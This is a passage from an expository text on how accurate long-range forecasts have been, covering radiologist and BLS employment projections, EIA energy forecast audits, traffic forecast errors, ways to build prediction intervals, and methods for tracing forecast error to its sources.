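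Congress set up a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, which reported in 1966. Its answer rests on some simple arithmetic:

growth in hours of work ≈ growth in output − growth in output per hour

Suppose output per hour grows 3 percent a year and the labor force 1.5 percent. Output must then grow about 4.5 percent a year to keep unemployment from rising. If it grows only 3.5 percent, unemployment rises even if technology is improving no faster than before. The commission found that productivity growth had risen from about 2 percent a year before the war to about 3 percent after it. But it held that technology "eliminates jobs, not work", and blamed the unemployment mainly on output growing too slowly to keep up with productivity and a growing labor force.

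Later employment data supported the commission. After a large tax cut in 1964 and then heavy spending on the Vietnam War, unemployment fell to 3.8 percent in 1966 and 3.5 percent in 1969. Civilian employment rose from 69 million in 1964 to 99 million in 1980, while the labor force grew by 7 million more people than the Bureau had expected.

The commission claimed less than people often remember. It judged a sharp break in technical progress unlikely over the next decade and did not look much further ahead. It expected many individual workers to lose their jobs, and recommended a floor under family incomes and public employment for people who could not find other work. Neither the commission nor its opponents foresaw that productivity growth would fall by about half after 1973.

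### The radiologists

In late 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He expected software to read scans better than people within five years, or perhaps ten, and ten years have now passed.

In 2025 American hospitals were short of radiologists, even though regulators had cleared more than 700 AI tools for radiology for sale. Training programs offered about 1,200 places, a record, and average pay was around $520,000, among the highest of any medical specialty. The Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists, 55 percent more than in 2016. In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics still expected jobs for health practitioners, the group that includes doctors, to grow 8 percent by 2035, more than twice as fast as jobs overall.

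The forecast of a falling need for radiologists went from one task to a whole occupation. The steps between them are

radiologists needed = scans × hours per scan ÷ hours each radiologist works

Hinton's prediction concerned image interpretation, which is only part of the time radiologists spend per scan. One study found that they spent only about 36 percent of their working time interpreting images and the rest on things like supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. If software halves interpretation time, hours per scan fall by 18 percent, and a 22 percent increase in scans is enough to keep the need for radiologists the same. If software takes over interpretation completely, scans must increase by 56 percent to keep it the same. An aging population needs more scans, and doctors order more of them when results come back faster.

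Rules kept radiologists' work per scan from falling as far as the software allowed. In the United States, a licensed doctor normally has to sign the report, and insurers pay for that doctor's reading. Hospitals also changed their workflows to use the tools, for example by having software move urgent scans to the front of the queue while a radiologist still read every scan.

Whether the forecast was wrong or only early depends on which of these responses is keeping radiologists employed. Licensing rules only delay automation, because governments can change them. In 2022 a company in Lithuania obtained European approval for software that reports on healthy chest X-rays without a radiologist. Redesigning the work helps only as long as there are tasks the software can't do. New demand can offset automation for decades, but it won't keep radiologists employed if the hours they spend per scan approach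 zero.

Cash machines spread from the 1970s, and because each branch then needed fewer tellers, banks opened more branches. The number of American tellers kept growing until about 2007, when it reached about 600,000. It has since fallen by about 40 percent, as customers moved to banking by phone and computer. A conclusion in 2005 that automation had not hurt teller employment would have held for about two more years.

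In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that his prediction had been wrong about timing but not about direction. He may prove right about direction, but workforce planners needed the timing to be right too. Radiologists train for at least five years after medical school, so if hospitals had followed his advice to stop training them, there would have been fewer radiologists throughout the 2020s. Roughly 1,000 people enter the specialty each year, so losing five classes would have left the country with more than a tenth fewer radiologists during a shortage.

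### Wrong totals and changed jobs

The Bureau projects occupations in two stages. It first estimates how many people each industry will employ, then divides them among occupations:

jobs in an occupation = sum over all industries of (the industry's employment × the occupation's share of it)

Statisticians call the shares of an industry's workers in each occupation staffing patterns. A projection for typists can be wrong because insurers hire more people overall than expected or because each insurer needs fewer typists.

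Suppose the Bureau projects that insurers will employ 1 million people, 10 percent of them typists, or 100,000. Insurers actually employ 1.1 million, but word processors have cut the typists' share to 6 percent, or 66,000. With the correct employment total, the Bureau would have projected 110,000 typists and missed by 44,000 instead of 34,000. The overestimate came entirely from the staffing pattern, and the low employment total partly offset it.

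The Bureau's evaluations suggest that its projections are more accurate for total employment than for individual industries. For 1980, Tschetter (1984) found that the Bureau had underestimated both labor force growth and unemployment, and that the two errors largely offset each other in total employment. The projections for individual industries missed by an average of 90,000 jobs, or 15 percent, although the larger differences were mostly in small industries. According to Saunders (1992), the projections for 1990 often missed major structural shifts.

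Economists who evaluated the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 1988–2000 employment projections found that the Bureau had been right about most broad occupations. The main source of error was its projected changes in staffing patterns, the shares of each occupation within an industry. The economists attributed this mainly to caution, since the Bureau tended to expect smaller changes than occurred. Bishop and Carter (1991), in *How Accurate Are Recent BLS Occupational Projections?*, describe one consequence of such errors in earlier projections. In the early 1980s, some analysts used the Bureau's projections to argue that low-skilled jobs would grow faster than skilled ones, but the Bureau had underestimated professional and managerial work.

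No other organization made comparable projections for 2000 (*Evaluating BLS Projections*, 2005), so it is hard to say whether anyone else would have done better than the Bureau. Still, its projections are much more reliable for the size of the workforce than for a single occupation, which is what a college needs when deciding how many people to train.

### How the Bureau now builds in AI

AI enters the Bureau's projections mainly through the staffing patterns. Its economists used published scores of how much of each occupation's work AI could do or assist to choose which occupations to study. For those, they asked whether AI would replace workers, make them more productive or create extra demand for their services, and then adjusted their shares of employment. Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025), in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, applied this method to several occupations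 and reported projected growth by 2033 of 5.2 percent for lawyers and 1.2 percent for paralegals.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics deliberately keeps its adjustments for AI small. According to its August 2026 factsheet, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, the Bureau's economists assume that productivity and technology will progress at about their historical rate, and depart from past patterns only where they find convincing evidence. They argue that employers take time to learn to use new technology, but concede that recent AI progress could break the pattern. The Bureau's own evaluators blamed the same caution for most of the error in its 1988–2000 occupational projections.

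In its latest *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment will grow from 170.3 million jobs in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035, an increase of 3.5 percent, compared with 10.9 percent over the previous decade. It expects office and administrative jobs to fall by 752,100, or 4 percent, partly because of AI, and jobs for data scientists to grow by 34.6 percent.

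Alongside the projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which rates each occupation's exposure to AI as low, moderate, high or very high. The Bureau's statisticians combined three sets of scores that estimate what AI could do in theory with two that measure what people use it for, based on records from Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. They ranked all 831 occupations on each set, took the median rank for the theoretical scores and for the usage scores, and used a clustering algorithm to sort the occupations into four groups. The Bureau warns that the ratings are not forecasts of job losses. The theoretical scores also assume AI no more capable than it was in mid-2023, which is badly out of date by late 2026.

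The first employment figures already provide a test of the cautious approach. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses in Roles Exposed* (2026) reports that jobs in 18 occupations the Bureau had flagged as exposed to AI fell by 0.2 percent in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8 percent. The number of customer service representatives fell by 4.8 percent, according to the Daily Herald, whereas the Bureau had projected a decline of about 5 percent over the whole decade from 2023. The yearly count and the projection come from different data, and companies also move call centers abroad, so the year's loss is not all due to AI. But two more years of similar losses would make the Bureau's employment projection for 2033 far too high.

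## Audits of large sets of forecasts

The Bureau of Labor Statistics checks its old projections whether they turned out well or badly, so its record is a better guide to risk than a famous failure such as Iridium. To judge the risk in a new forecast, a planner needs a base rate, the share of comparable forecasts that missed by a given amount. Suppose utilities made 400 ten-year demand forecasts, and 20 of them were more than a quarter too high. If historians wrote accurately about ten of those 20, a reader who knew only their books would conclude that such forecasts always fail. The base rate is 5 percent, but calculating it requires all 400 forecasts, including the 390 that no one wrote about.

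The best material for an audit comes from agencies that forecast the same quantities year after year and keep their old forecasts. EIA, for example, has published its Annual Energy Outlook almost every year since 1982.

### Thirty years of official energy projections

In 2018, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published an audit of 17 quantities that EIA projects. They covered the price, production and consumption of oil, gas and coal, the price and sales of electricity, energy use in homes, businesses, transport and in total, gross domestic product (GDP), and inflation. For each quantity they compared the main projection in every edition with what happened between 1985 and 2014:

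error = (projected value − actual value) ÷ actual value

Projections for distant years usually have larger errors, so the researchers grouped the errors by horizon: 1 to 5, 6 to 10 and 11 to 21 years. Within each group, they called an error extreme if it was among the 2.5 percent furthest above zero or the 2.5 percent furthest below. At horizons of 1 to 5 years, a projection of natural gas production was extreme if it was more than 12 percent too high or more than 20 percent too low.

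By this definition, about one error in twenty is extreme for every quantity, however good or bad the forecasts are. The audit can therefore show when the worst misses happened, but not whether energy projections are reliable in general. For 15 of the 17 quantities, extreme errors were more frequent in 2005–2014 than in the decade before. For ten quantities, every extreme over-projection in the 30 years fell in that last decade. The ten were the production and consumption of gas and of coal, oil production, electricity sales, GDP, total energy use, and energy use in homes and in transport. Of all EIA's projections of 2012 coal consumption, 47 percent were extreme over-projections.

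One quantity had 197 projections for years before 2005. If each had an independent 2.5 percent chance of being an extreme over-projection, the probability that none of them was would be 0.975^197, or about 0.7 percent. If the quantities were also independent of each other, it would be practically impossible for ten of the 17 to have no extreme over-projections by chance. But the errors are not independent, because a recession makes projections of coal, electricity and transport too high all at once. The ten quantities therefore partly count the same event several times.

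The researchers therefore simulated 1,000 artificial sets of errors at each of several levels of correlation between the quantities.

| Chance of the result at a correlation of | 0 | 50% | 75% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme errors become more frequent for 15 quantities | 0.1% | 1.6% | 5.7% | 13.4% | 30.5% |
| All extreme over-projections fall in the last decade for ten quantities | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

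With the correlations found in EIA's forecast errors, the chance of the 15-quantity result stayed below 5 percent and the chance of the ten-quantity result stayed below 0.5 percent.

These simulations leave out another kind of correlation. An edition that is too high for 2010 is usually too high for 2011, and successive editions share most of their assumptions. The researchers estimate that allowing for this could push the chance of the 15-quantity result above 5 percent. The ten-quantity result would hold unless these correlations were consistently 99 percent or more, and the median they measured was 75 percent. There is therefore strong evidence that the worst over-projections bunched in one decade, but only moderate evidence that extreme errors in general became more common.

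The start date of the series explains a little of the bunching. The series began in 1982, so no projection with an eleven-year horizon could come due before 1993, and most of the long-range errors were bound to fall late. But for those ten quantities, the short-range over-projections of 2005–2014 were also the largest on record.

The researchers also looked at how much the quantities themselves changed from year to year since 1949, recording the largest yearly rise and largest yearly fall for each. Of these 34 extremes, nine came in 2005–2014, including a 54 percent drop in natural gas prices in 2009. Seven came in the previous 30 years, and the other 18 between 1950 and 1974. This clustering is weak evidence of anything new, since the simulations with realistic correlations produced nine or more in the last decade 27 percent of the time. The calm between 1975 and 2004 may have been the unusual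 period, which matters for anyone who judges risk by recent experience. When the researchers analyzed the finances of a terminal for exporting liquefied natural gas, whether they allowed for the errors of 2005–2014 made the difference between a profit and a loss.

Several causes have been suggested, but not established, for the errors in these energy forecasts. Forecasters in the 1990s expected much more gas from offshore wells and Canada than those sources supplied, so gas was at first scarcer than projected. Shale later made it far more plentiful than projected. The financial crisis cut demand, driving per person stopped growing, and industry used less energy. Some of the extreme errors date from 2005 and 2006, before both the recession and the shale boom, so no single event accounts for them all.

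### How EIA scores itself

EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022), one of the agency's audits of its own forecasts, compares the main projections in editions since 1994 with outcomes up to 2021. The averages mix projections for the next year with those for two decades ahead, and the solar figures start with the 2007 edition.

| Quantity | Average miss, either direction | Share of projections that were too high |
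|---|---|---|
| Electricity sales | 7.4% | 71% |
| Total energy use | 9.2% | 81% |
| Energy intensity | 11.7% | 96% |
| Coal consumption | 36.0% | 80% |
| Price of imported crude oil | 45.6% | 33% |
| Solar generation | 46.2% | 20% |
| Price of gas for power plants | 46.9% | 58% |

EIA generally projects consumption more accurately than prices, partly because people keep cars, furnaces and machines for years. Its projections of net petroleum imports are the least accurate, with an average miss of 488 percent. Like the gas terminals' market, net imports are the difference between two large numbers, and as the actual figure approached zero, even a modest miss became a huge percentage error.

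EIA's forecasts assume no new laws, and new laws have mostly reduced energy intensity, so EIA overestimated intensity almost every time. It recognized the problem in the 1990s, when it wrote in its *Annual Energy Outlook Forecast Evaluation* that the assumption "virtually guarantees that the forecasts will be in error". The same assumption led EIA to underestimate solar power, because Congress kept extending tax credits that were due to expire.

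The latest audit, EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026), finds the same pattern in more recent data. US energy use has been roughly flat since the mid-2000s, while successive editions projected growth. Coal use fell faster than in EIA's main projection and most of its alternative ones, and wind and solar grew faster than in the main one. In some years, gas production exceeded even the scenario EIA designed to represent unusually abundant supply. Nuclear generation and electricity prices stayed fairly close to the projections. In this edition, EIA replaced the tables of percentage errors with a data file, so readers have to calculate average errors themselves.

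### Traffic on 1,291 road projects

*The changing accuracy of traffic forecasts* uses the largest known collection of road forecasts, with traffic counts for 1,291 projects in the United States and Europe. Traffic after opening was 6 percent below forecast on average, and the mean absolute deviation (the average size of the miss, regardless of direction) was 17 percent. In a longer National Academies report on this research, traffic on 90 percent of projects was between 38 percent below and 37 percent above forecast.

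Such misses often do little harm, because engineers build roads in whole lanes. The forecast was accurate to within half a lane in 95 percent of cases. Fewer lanes would have been enough in 4 percent of cases, and the road needed more in 1 percent. These figures cover only traffic when a road opens, so they do not show how accurate the forecasts were for the road's twentieth year.

The average shortfall came mostly from errors in the forecasts' economic inputs. For each percentage point of unemployment in the opening year, traffic was about 3 percent lower relative to the forecast. A road that opened at 9.5 percent unemployment would therefore carry about 15 percent less traffic than one with the same forecast that opened at 4.5 percent. After an adjustment for high unemployment between 2008 and 2014, average traffic would have been 1 percent above forecast instead of 6 percent below. The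 adjustment does not explain the 17 percent mean absolute deviation, because overestimates and underestimates cancel in an average but not in that measure.

Forecasters also tended to assume that current economic conditions would continue. Forecasts made in years of high unemployment were more likely to be too low.

Roads that opened between the 1980s and the early 2000s carried more traffic than forecast on average, as in the Minnesota study, while later roads carried less. The National Academies' researchers suggest that rising car ownership and women's employment had pushed traffic above the forecasts until both largely stopped rising. A planner who raised every new forecast in 2004 to correct for the earlier underestimates would have made the forecasts less accurate.

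More recent forecasts were more accurate, but the comparison may overstate the improvement. Agencies have tended to keep records of minor work, such as repaving, only in recent years, and traffic is easier to predict for such work than for a new highway. The sample also isn't random. Agencies supplied whatever records they had, and one might have kept only those of its largest projects while another kept everything since 2000. The most accurate agencies missed by 13.7 percent on average and the least accurate by 32 percent, but the difference could reflect their projects as well as their forecasters. The base rate also leaves out the freeways that residents stopped in San Francisco and Boston.

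### Turning past errors into a range

A planner can use an audit to put a range around a new forecast that contains the outcome as often as it is supposed to. Forecasters often publish high and low scenarios instead. Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, checked EIA's scenarios for 18 quantities in editions from 2003 to 2014. The actual value fell between the lowest and highest scenarios only 14 percent of the time. EIA does not claim that its scenarios cover a particular share of outcomes, and most of them change only one or two assumptions at a time, but readers can easily take them as a range.

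A simple alternative to the official scenarios is to collect all the errors that past editions made at a given horizon, calculate their standard deviation (a measure of how widely they scatter), and put a bell curve with that standard deviation around the new projection. About 95 percent of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its middle. Kaack and colleagues estimated the standard deviations from outcomes up to 2002 and tested this method on later editions against three other ways of using past data. It was the best of the four for nine of the 18 quantities and best or second best for 14, and it beat the official scenarios for all 18.

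In tests, shifting each new projection to correct for past bias made it worse for most quantities, as it would have for traffic in 2004. For ten of the 18 quantities, simply assuming that nothing would change was more accurate than EIA's projections.

EIA now publishes standard deviations calculated by this method, so anyone can build a range. Suppose a new edition projects electricity sales of 4,000 terawatt-hours ten years ahead. In the 2022 retrospective the standard deviation at that horizon is 8.6 percent, so 95 percent of errors should lie between about −17 and +17 percent. EIA measures errors relative to the actual value, so the formula for the outcome is

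actual value = projected value ÷ (1 + error)

This gives a range from 4,000 ÷ 1.17, about 3,420 terawatt-hours, to 4,000 ÷ 0.83, about 4,810.

For prices, the method uses the logarithm of the ratio between projection and outcome, since a price can triple but cannot fall by more than 100 percent. The standard deviation for the price of gas at ten years is 0.66, and 1.96 × 0.66 is 1.29. Since e^1.29 is about 3.6, the 95 percent range runs from the projection divided by 3.6 to the projection multiplied by 3.6. If EIA projects a gas price of $4, the range is about $1.10 to $14.60, so the projection is of little help to a company considering a gas project that needs $6 to break even.

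It is a misuse of the method to build a range from the standard deviation alone when past errors are mostly in the same direction, as they were for solar power. The errors in EIA's ten-year projections of solar generation have a standard deviation of only 6 percent, although its solar projections missed by 46 percent on average. A standard deviation measures scatter around the average error, so it is small when projections are all too low by a similar amount. A range built from that 6 percent would have been narrow and would almost always have missed the actual value.

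Coal forecasts show that past errors are a guide to future ones only as long as the future is about as surprising as the past. Kaack and colleagues, using editions from 1982 to 2016, put the standard deviation of ten-year errors in coal consumption at 19 percent, while EIA's 2022 retrospective puts it at 41 percent. Part of the difference is because EIA leaves out the editions before 1994, but the collapse in coal use also added many large errors. For electricity sales, the same two sources give 8.0 and 8.6 percent.

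### Why a bell curve understates large misses

A bell curve fits well when an error is the sum of many small, independent causes, but a structural surprise is a single large cause that affects every forecast made before it. An invented quantity illustrates the effect on the range. Its forecast errors have a standard deviation of 3 percent in calm decades and 9 percent in decades with a structural surprise, and the two kinds of decade are equally common.

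An analyst who pools all the errors finds a standard deviation of 6.7 percent. A bell curve of that width gives a 0.29 percent chance of a miss larger than 20 percent. Such misses almost never happen in calm decades but happen 2.6 percent of the time in the others, so the overall chance is 1.3 percent, more than four times higher. For misses above 30 percent, the bell curve gives a chance of about one in 130,000, while the actual chance is about one in 2,300. Even with the correct pooled width, the curve understates the chance of misses large enough to bankrupt a utility.

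Real forecasts show the same excess of large misses. *Quantifying the credibility of energy projections from trends in past data* (Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues, 1994) compared projections with outcomes for more than 170 parts of the American energy sector. The bell curve underestimated how often extreme outcomes occurred. A triangular distribution, which some analysts prefer because it is easy to draw, did even worse because it assigns zero probability to outcomes outside its range.

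In a companion paper, *Statistics of Past Errors as a Source of Safety Factors*, Shlyakhter measured the errors in EIA's 1983, 1985 and 1987 projections for 1990 against the forecasters' own ranges. For example, if the low, middle and high values were 90, 100 and 110, the half-range would be 10, and an outcome of 130 would be a miss of three half-ranges. Shlyakhter treated a half-range as one standard deviation, which assumes that forecasters meant their range to contain the outcome about two thirds of the time.

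Suppose forecasters are right on average but underestimate their own uncertainty by an amount that varies from case to case. Large misses then become much more common than in a bell curve, and their chance falls off exponentially:

chance of a miss larger than x half-ranges ≈ e^(−x ÷ (0.7u + 0.6))

The formula works for x of 3 or more and u of 1 or more. The number u measures forecasters' overconfidence, and Shlyakhter estimates it from the record. It was about 1 for measurements in nuclear physics, so even physicists understated their errors, and 3.4 for the energy projections. At 3.4, the chance of missing by more than three half-ranges is over a third, compared with about one in 370 under a bell curve. A range that contained 95 percent of outcomes would have to extend about nine half-ranges to each side, instead of the two that a bell curve implies. Projections for broad parts of the economy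 did no better against their own ranges than projections for narrow ones.

Shlyakhter had already left out the roughly one quarter of cases in which the miss was too large to result from any reasonable change in the model's inputs. Some of those misses probably look so large because the published range was absurdly narrow, but these are also the cases to check for structural surprises. In *Uncertainties in Modeling Low Probability/High Consequence Events*, Shlyakhter and Kammen applied the same kind of formula to national population projections and sea-level rise.

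The bell curve did poorly in Shlyakhter's test but best in Kaack and colleagues' test, partly because Shlyakhter took its width from the forecasters' own ranges, which were far too narrow, while Kaack and colleagues took it from actual errors. Kaack and colleagues' scoring method also rewards a good fit across all outcomes, and a test on about ten editions contains too few extreme errors to show whether a method predicts them well. They warn that such errors are frequent in energy forecasting and that a bell curve may underestimate them. A planner can reasonably use past errors to set the everyday range and then assume that misses far outside it are several times more likely than the curve implies.

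### Inventions and world politics

Scoring a prediction about an invention is harder than comparing a traffic forecast with a count, because someone has to decide whether the prediction came true.

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In a review published in 2002, Richard Albright had a panel score the list. The panel judged that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time. About 80 percent of those in computing and communications had, but fewer than half had in every other field. Albright attributed the difference to long, steady improvements in the technology underlying computing and communications. Kahn and Wiener were therefore good at judging what a sustained trend would make possible and overconfident about everything else. The score doesn't account for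 innovations they left off the list, and a device can arrive on time and still fail commercially, as the Picturephone did.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts on politics and economics from 284 experts, starting in the 1980s. As a group, they were less accurate than simple rules that extended recent trends. Most of the questions covered only a few years. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues scored much longer-range forecasts, which experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. These forecasts were about slow changes, namely which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would move. Subject specialists were more accurate than generalists about nuclear proliferation but not about borders. Accuracy also fell faster as the horizon lengthened on subjects where expertise did not help.

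These results are mildly encouraging, since some experts evidently knew something useful about the distant future. But Tetlock and colleagues chose the questions to give forecasters a fair chance. Most borders stay where they are for 25 years, so a forecaster who always predicts no change will usually be right but will miss every change that does happen.

### Misses without causes

An audit cannot determine why a forecast missed. The audits record EIA's overestimates of 2012 coal use as a single percentage. If the economy was weaker than EIA assumed, that would be an input error. If power companies switched to cheap gas more readily than the model allowed, and older records could have shown this, that would be a parameter error. Shale drilling, which changed how companies produce gas, was a structural surprise. EIA's 2026 retrospective attributes lower-than-projected U.S. energy use to new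 efficiency rules, slow growth after 2008, the pandemic and a shift away from heavy industry, but does not estimate how much each contributed.

The road audit's adjustment for unemployment relies on a statistical association across many projects, and does not explain the error on any particular road. To find out what went wrong on individual roads, the National Academies' researchers went back to the original documents for six projects. The causes differed almost every time. On one road in Ohio, cars moved more slowly than the model assumed, so fewer drivers switched to it. On a bypass in Kentucky, the main problem was the forecast of traffic from outside the area. On a new bridge in Palm City, Florida, traffic was 60 percent below forecast, and the researchers could not work out why.

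## Studies that split forecast error into its sources

Audits measure how far a forecast missed, but planners also need to know where the error came from to improve the next one. Researchers can find out by comparing each part of the forecast with what happened, or by rerunning the old model with corrected inputs. Few have done either, but those who have often found that an accurate forecast contained large errors that happened to cancel out.

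### How errors add and cancel

Energy use is GDP multiplied by energy intensity. When a forecaster gets both wrong, logarithms give the cleanest accounting, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

ln(forecast energy ÷ actual energy) = ln(forecast GDP ÷ actual GDP) + ln(forecast intensity ÷ actual intensity)

If a forecaster puts GDP 15 percent too high and energy intensity 15 percent too low, the log errors are +0.140 and −0.163. These add up to −0.023, so the energy forecast is only about 2 percent too low, and anyone who checked only that total would think the forecaster had done very well.

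EIA's record is similar. O'Neill and Desai (2003), in *The Accuracy of Past Projections of U.S. Energy Consumption*, compared the main projection in each Annual Energy Outlook since 1982 with what happened. Projections of total energy use missed by about 4 percent on average at horizons of 10 to 13 years, and by about half that at shorter horizons. But at horizons of ten years or more, EIA projected GDP more than 15 percent too high and energy intensity more than 15 percent too low.

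The 15 percent figures are errors in the projected trend. EIA's estimates of GDP in the year a projection began were consistently too low, so O'Neill and Desai corrected each projection for its starting point. They also fitted a smooth trend to the actual figures, so that a cold winter or a brief price spike would not count as forecast error. Without these corrections, the average errors in GDP and intensity beyond ten years were between 10 and 20 percent. The exact sizes of the errors are uncertain because few editions are old enough to check at such long horizons. EIA's own evaluation (EIA 2005) shows the same pattern, with average errors of about 5.5 percent for GDP and 5.7 percent for energy intensity, but only 2.6 percent for carbon dioxide emissions, which depend mainly on how much energy the country uses.

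O'Neill and Desai conclude that improving only the GDP forecasts would make the energy forecasts worse. In the example above, correcting GDP but not intensity raises the error from 2 percent to 15 percent.

In a real model, however, changing the GDP figure would also change intensity. Suppose that in the forecaster's model energy use rises with the square root of GDP, an elasticity of 0.5. A GDP figure that is 15 percent too high then raises the energy forecast by only 7 percent, which lowers forecast intensity by nearly 7 percent. If the forecaster reran this model with the true GDP, the energy forecast would be 9 percent too low, so the wrong GDP figure caused more than two fifths of the apparent intensity error. O'Neill and Desai treat the intensity error as a genuine weakness of the energy projections, and most of it may be, but splitting a forecast into factors doesn't show what the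 model would have forecast with the correct GDP.

They suggest several reasons for the low intensity figures but do not test them. EIA's model may have made energy use respond too weakly to rising incomes, the energy prices fed into it may have been too high, or its assumed efficiency gains may have been too large.

The long-range errors that O'Neill and Desai measured come from editions published in the 1980s and early 1990s, and the direction of the error has since reversed. In the editions since 1994, EIA has nearly always projected energy intensity too high, so correcting for the earlier bias would have made those projections worse.

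### Totals that were right by luck

Errors can also cancel between sectors. *An Evaluation of errors in US energy forecasts*, by Winebrake and Sakva, examined EIA's five-year forecasts made between 1982 and 1998 and found that the average error for total energy use was 0.1 percent. On average, the industry forecasts were 5.9 percent too high and the transport forecasts were 4.5 percent too low.

Total energy use is the sum of the sectors, so each sector's error counts in proportion to its share of the total. Industry used a little over a third of the country's energy in those years and transport a little over a quarter, so their errors contributed roughly +2.1 and −1.2 percentage points to the total error. Forecasts for homes and businesses must have been slightly too low for the total error to be only 0.1 percent. That figure is also an average over many years, so a forecast that was too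 high for one year could offset one that was too low for another.

These forecasts were reliable enough for a government estimating the country's total energy use, but not for an oil refiner planning for gasoline demand. *Evaluation of errors in national energy forecasts* (2005), Sakva's thesis on the same record, found errors of up to 250 percent in the energy price forecasts and found that EIA had consistently overestimated or underestimated almost every quantity.

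Errors can also cancel over time. *Resources in America's Future*, a 1963 study by Hans Landsberg and two colleagues at Resources for the Future, made errors for the 1960s and 1970s that offset each other. Its forecast was still on track in 1980, so a check then would have given no reason to doubt it. But its middle projection for energy use in 2000 was 141 exajoules, and the actual figure was 103. The whole 37 percent excess built up between 1980 and 2000, when energy use grew about 1.6 percentage points a year more slowly than projected.

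Landsberg revisited the study about two decades after publishing it and wrote that a forecaster is "a captive of the time of writing or calculating". In *Improving Long-Range Energy Modeling*, Koomey, Craig and colleagues call his retrospective one of the best and complain that forecasters rarely write them.

### Reruns with true inputs

Rerunning a forecast requires the old model, which usually nobody has kept. Lady (2010), in *Evaluating long term forecasts*, points out that someone would have to keep the software and the computers it ran on working for years, possibly decades. Parthasarathi and Levinson, for example, could not obtain the old traffic models in Minnesota.

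Lady's substitute for rerunning an old model is to make a simple copy of it while it still works. The analyst runs the model many times, changing the important assumptions one at a time and in combination, and fits a regression to the results. Years later, the analyst puts the actual values into the regression to estimate how much of the error came from each wrong assumption. Lady did this for the gas and electricity that homes and businesses use. The copy keeps the original model's flaws, as it must to stand in for a rerun.

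Craig and colleagues' check of Hudson and Jorgenson's 1979 work is the closest thing to a rerun of a famous forecast. Hudson and Jorgenson assumed that in 2000 crude oil would cost roughly $25 a barrel and electricity about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, in 2000 dollars. Both assumptions were close to the actual average prices, but their forecast of US energy use that year, 168 exajoules, was still 63 percent too high. Craig and colleagues chose this forecast because Hudson and Jorgenson were prominent, and write that they could have used any number of others like it.

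Sanstad, Koomey and Laitner worked in the opposite direction with similar forecasts, looking for the energy prices that would have given the right total. A rough calculation shows why these had to be several times higher than the real ones. Suppose that in the model a 1 percent rise in price cuts energy use by 0.4 percent. To bring 168 exajoules down to 103, prices would have to be

(168 ÷ 103)^(1 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 3.4

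times higher. If the response is 0.3 percent, they would have to be about 5 times higher. Americans were using energy as sparingly as the models expected of people who paid several times the actual price.

Part of the gap came from changes the models left out, such as efficiency standards and the decline of heavy industry. Some of it may also have come from underestimating how strongly demand responds to price. Craig and colleagues doubt that modelers can use responses estimated while prices were falling to study a future of rising prices. By 1979, forecasters had six years of data since the oil embargo, so a careful one might have found part of the stronger response. Missing that part was a parameter error.

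Hillard Huntington's 1994 study examined oil price forecasts for 1990 that a number of models had made in 1980, which were wrong by a factor of two to three. According to O'Neill and Desai's summary, Huntington found that wrong inputs caused the errors in the first half of the decade, mainly the figures for GDP and for oil production outside OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting countries. By the late 1980s the main cause was the models themselves, in which demand did not respond properly to price.

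It makes sense that the model's own faults took longer to appear. An EIA *retrospective review* notes that energy use reacts slowly to prices because people keep their equipment for years and companies are bound by contracts. A model with the wrong long-run response can therefore look sound for several years. Huntington studied one commodity in one unusual decade, but if the pattern is general, a check after five years will make a forecast's errors seem to come from bad inputs, even if the model is also wrong.

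### Road projects one at a time

Researchers on the National Academies' road audit also did "deep dives", or detailed studies of individual projects. In its review of earlier work, the National Cooperative Highway Research Program's *Traffic Forecasting Accuracy Assessment Research* explains that a deep dive can separate the effects of wrong inputs, faults in the model and changes to the project. But lessons from one road may not apply to another, as the team's own six deep dives showed.

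American transit agencies have partly solved the archiving problem. The Federal Transit Administration requires agencies that receive its large construction grants to save their forecasts at two planning stages and again when the government commits the money. About two years after a project opens, the agency compares the forecasts with the results and explains the differences. The only comparable program NCHRP knew of for untolled roads in North America and Europe is in England.

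The review also suggests that governments build rail lines only when the forecasts are high, a cause of error that neither better inputs nor a better model would remove. This could explain why rail lines carried 16 to 44 percent fewer passengers than forecast in a collection of 12 studies by Nicolaisen and Driscoll, while most studies of roads without tolls found 3 to 11 percent more traffic than forecast.

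Suppose three proposed lines would each carry 10,000 passengers a day, and forecasters predict 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000. The forecasts are right on average. If the government builds only lines with a forecast above 11,000, the one line that opens will carry 17 percent fewer passengers than forecast. A researcher who studied only completed lines would find a bias and might look for a change in society to explain it. Optimism among the planners would produce the same result. Nicolaisen and Driscoll found that even the most careful studies could give only rough indications of causes.

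### German growth forecasts

Economic forecasters publish much more often than energy forecasters, and their forecasts can be checked sooner. Engelke, Heinisch and Schult (2019), in *How Forecast Accuracy Depends on Conditioning Assumptions*, collected 1,390 forecasts of German GDP growth that 12 institutions made for 1992 to 2018, at horizons of up to two years. These forecasts depend on assumptions about the world outside Germany, so the researchers also collected the institutions' published assumptions about oil prices, the dollar exchange rate and the growth of world trade. All three were available for 622 forecasts.

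They squared every error, so that overestimates and underestimates would count alike, and regressed the squared errors in GDP on the squared errors in the assumptions. The regression explained about 75 percent of the variation in the squared GDP errors, and world trade mattered most. They also estimated that if every assumption had been correct, the typical error (the root mean squared error) would have fallen from 1.52 to 1.13 percentage points. Squaring these figures gives 2.31 and 1.28, so correct assumptions would have removed about 45 percent of the squared error.

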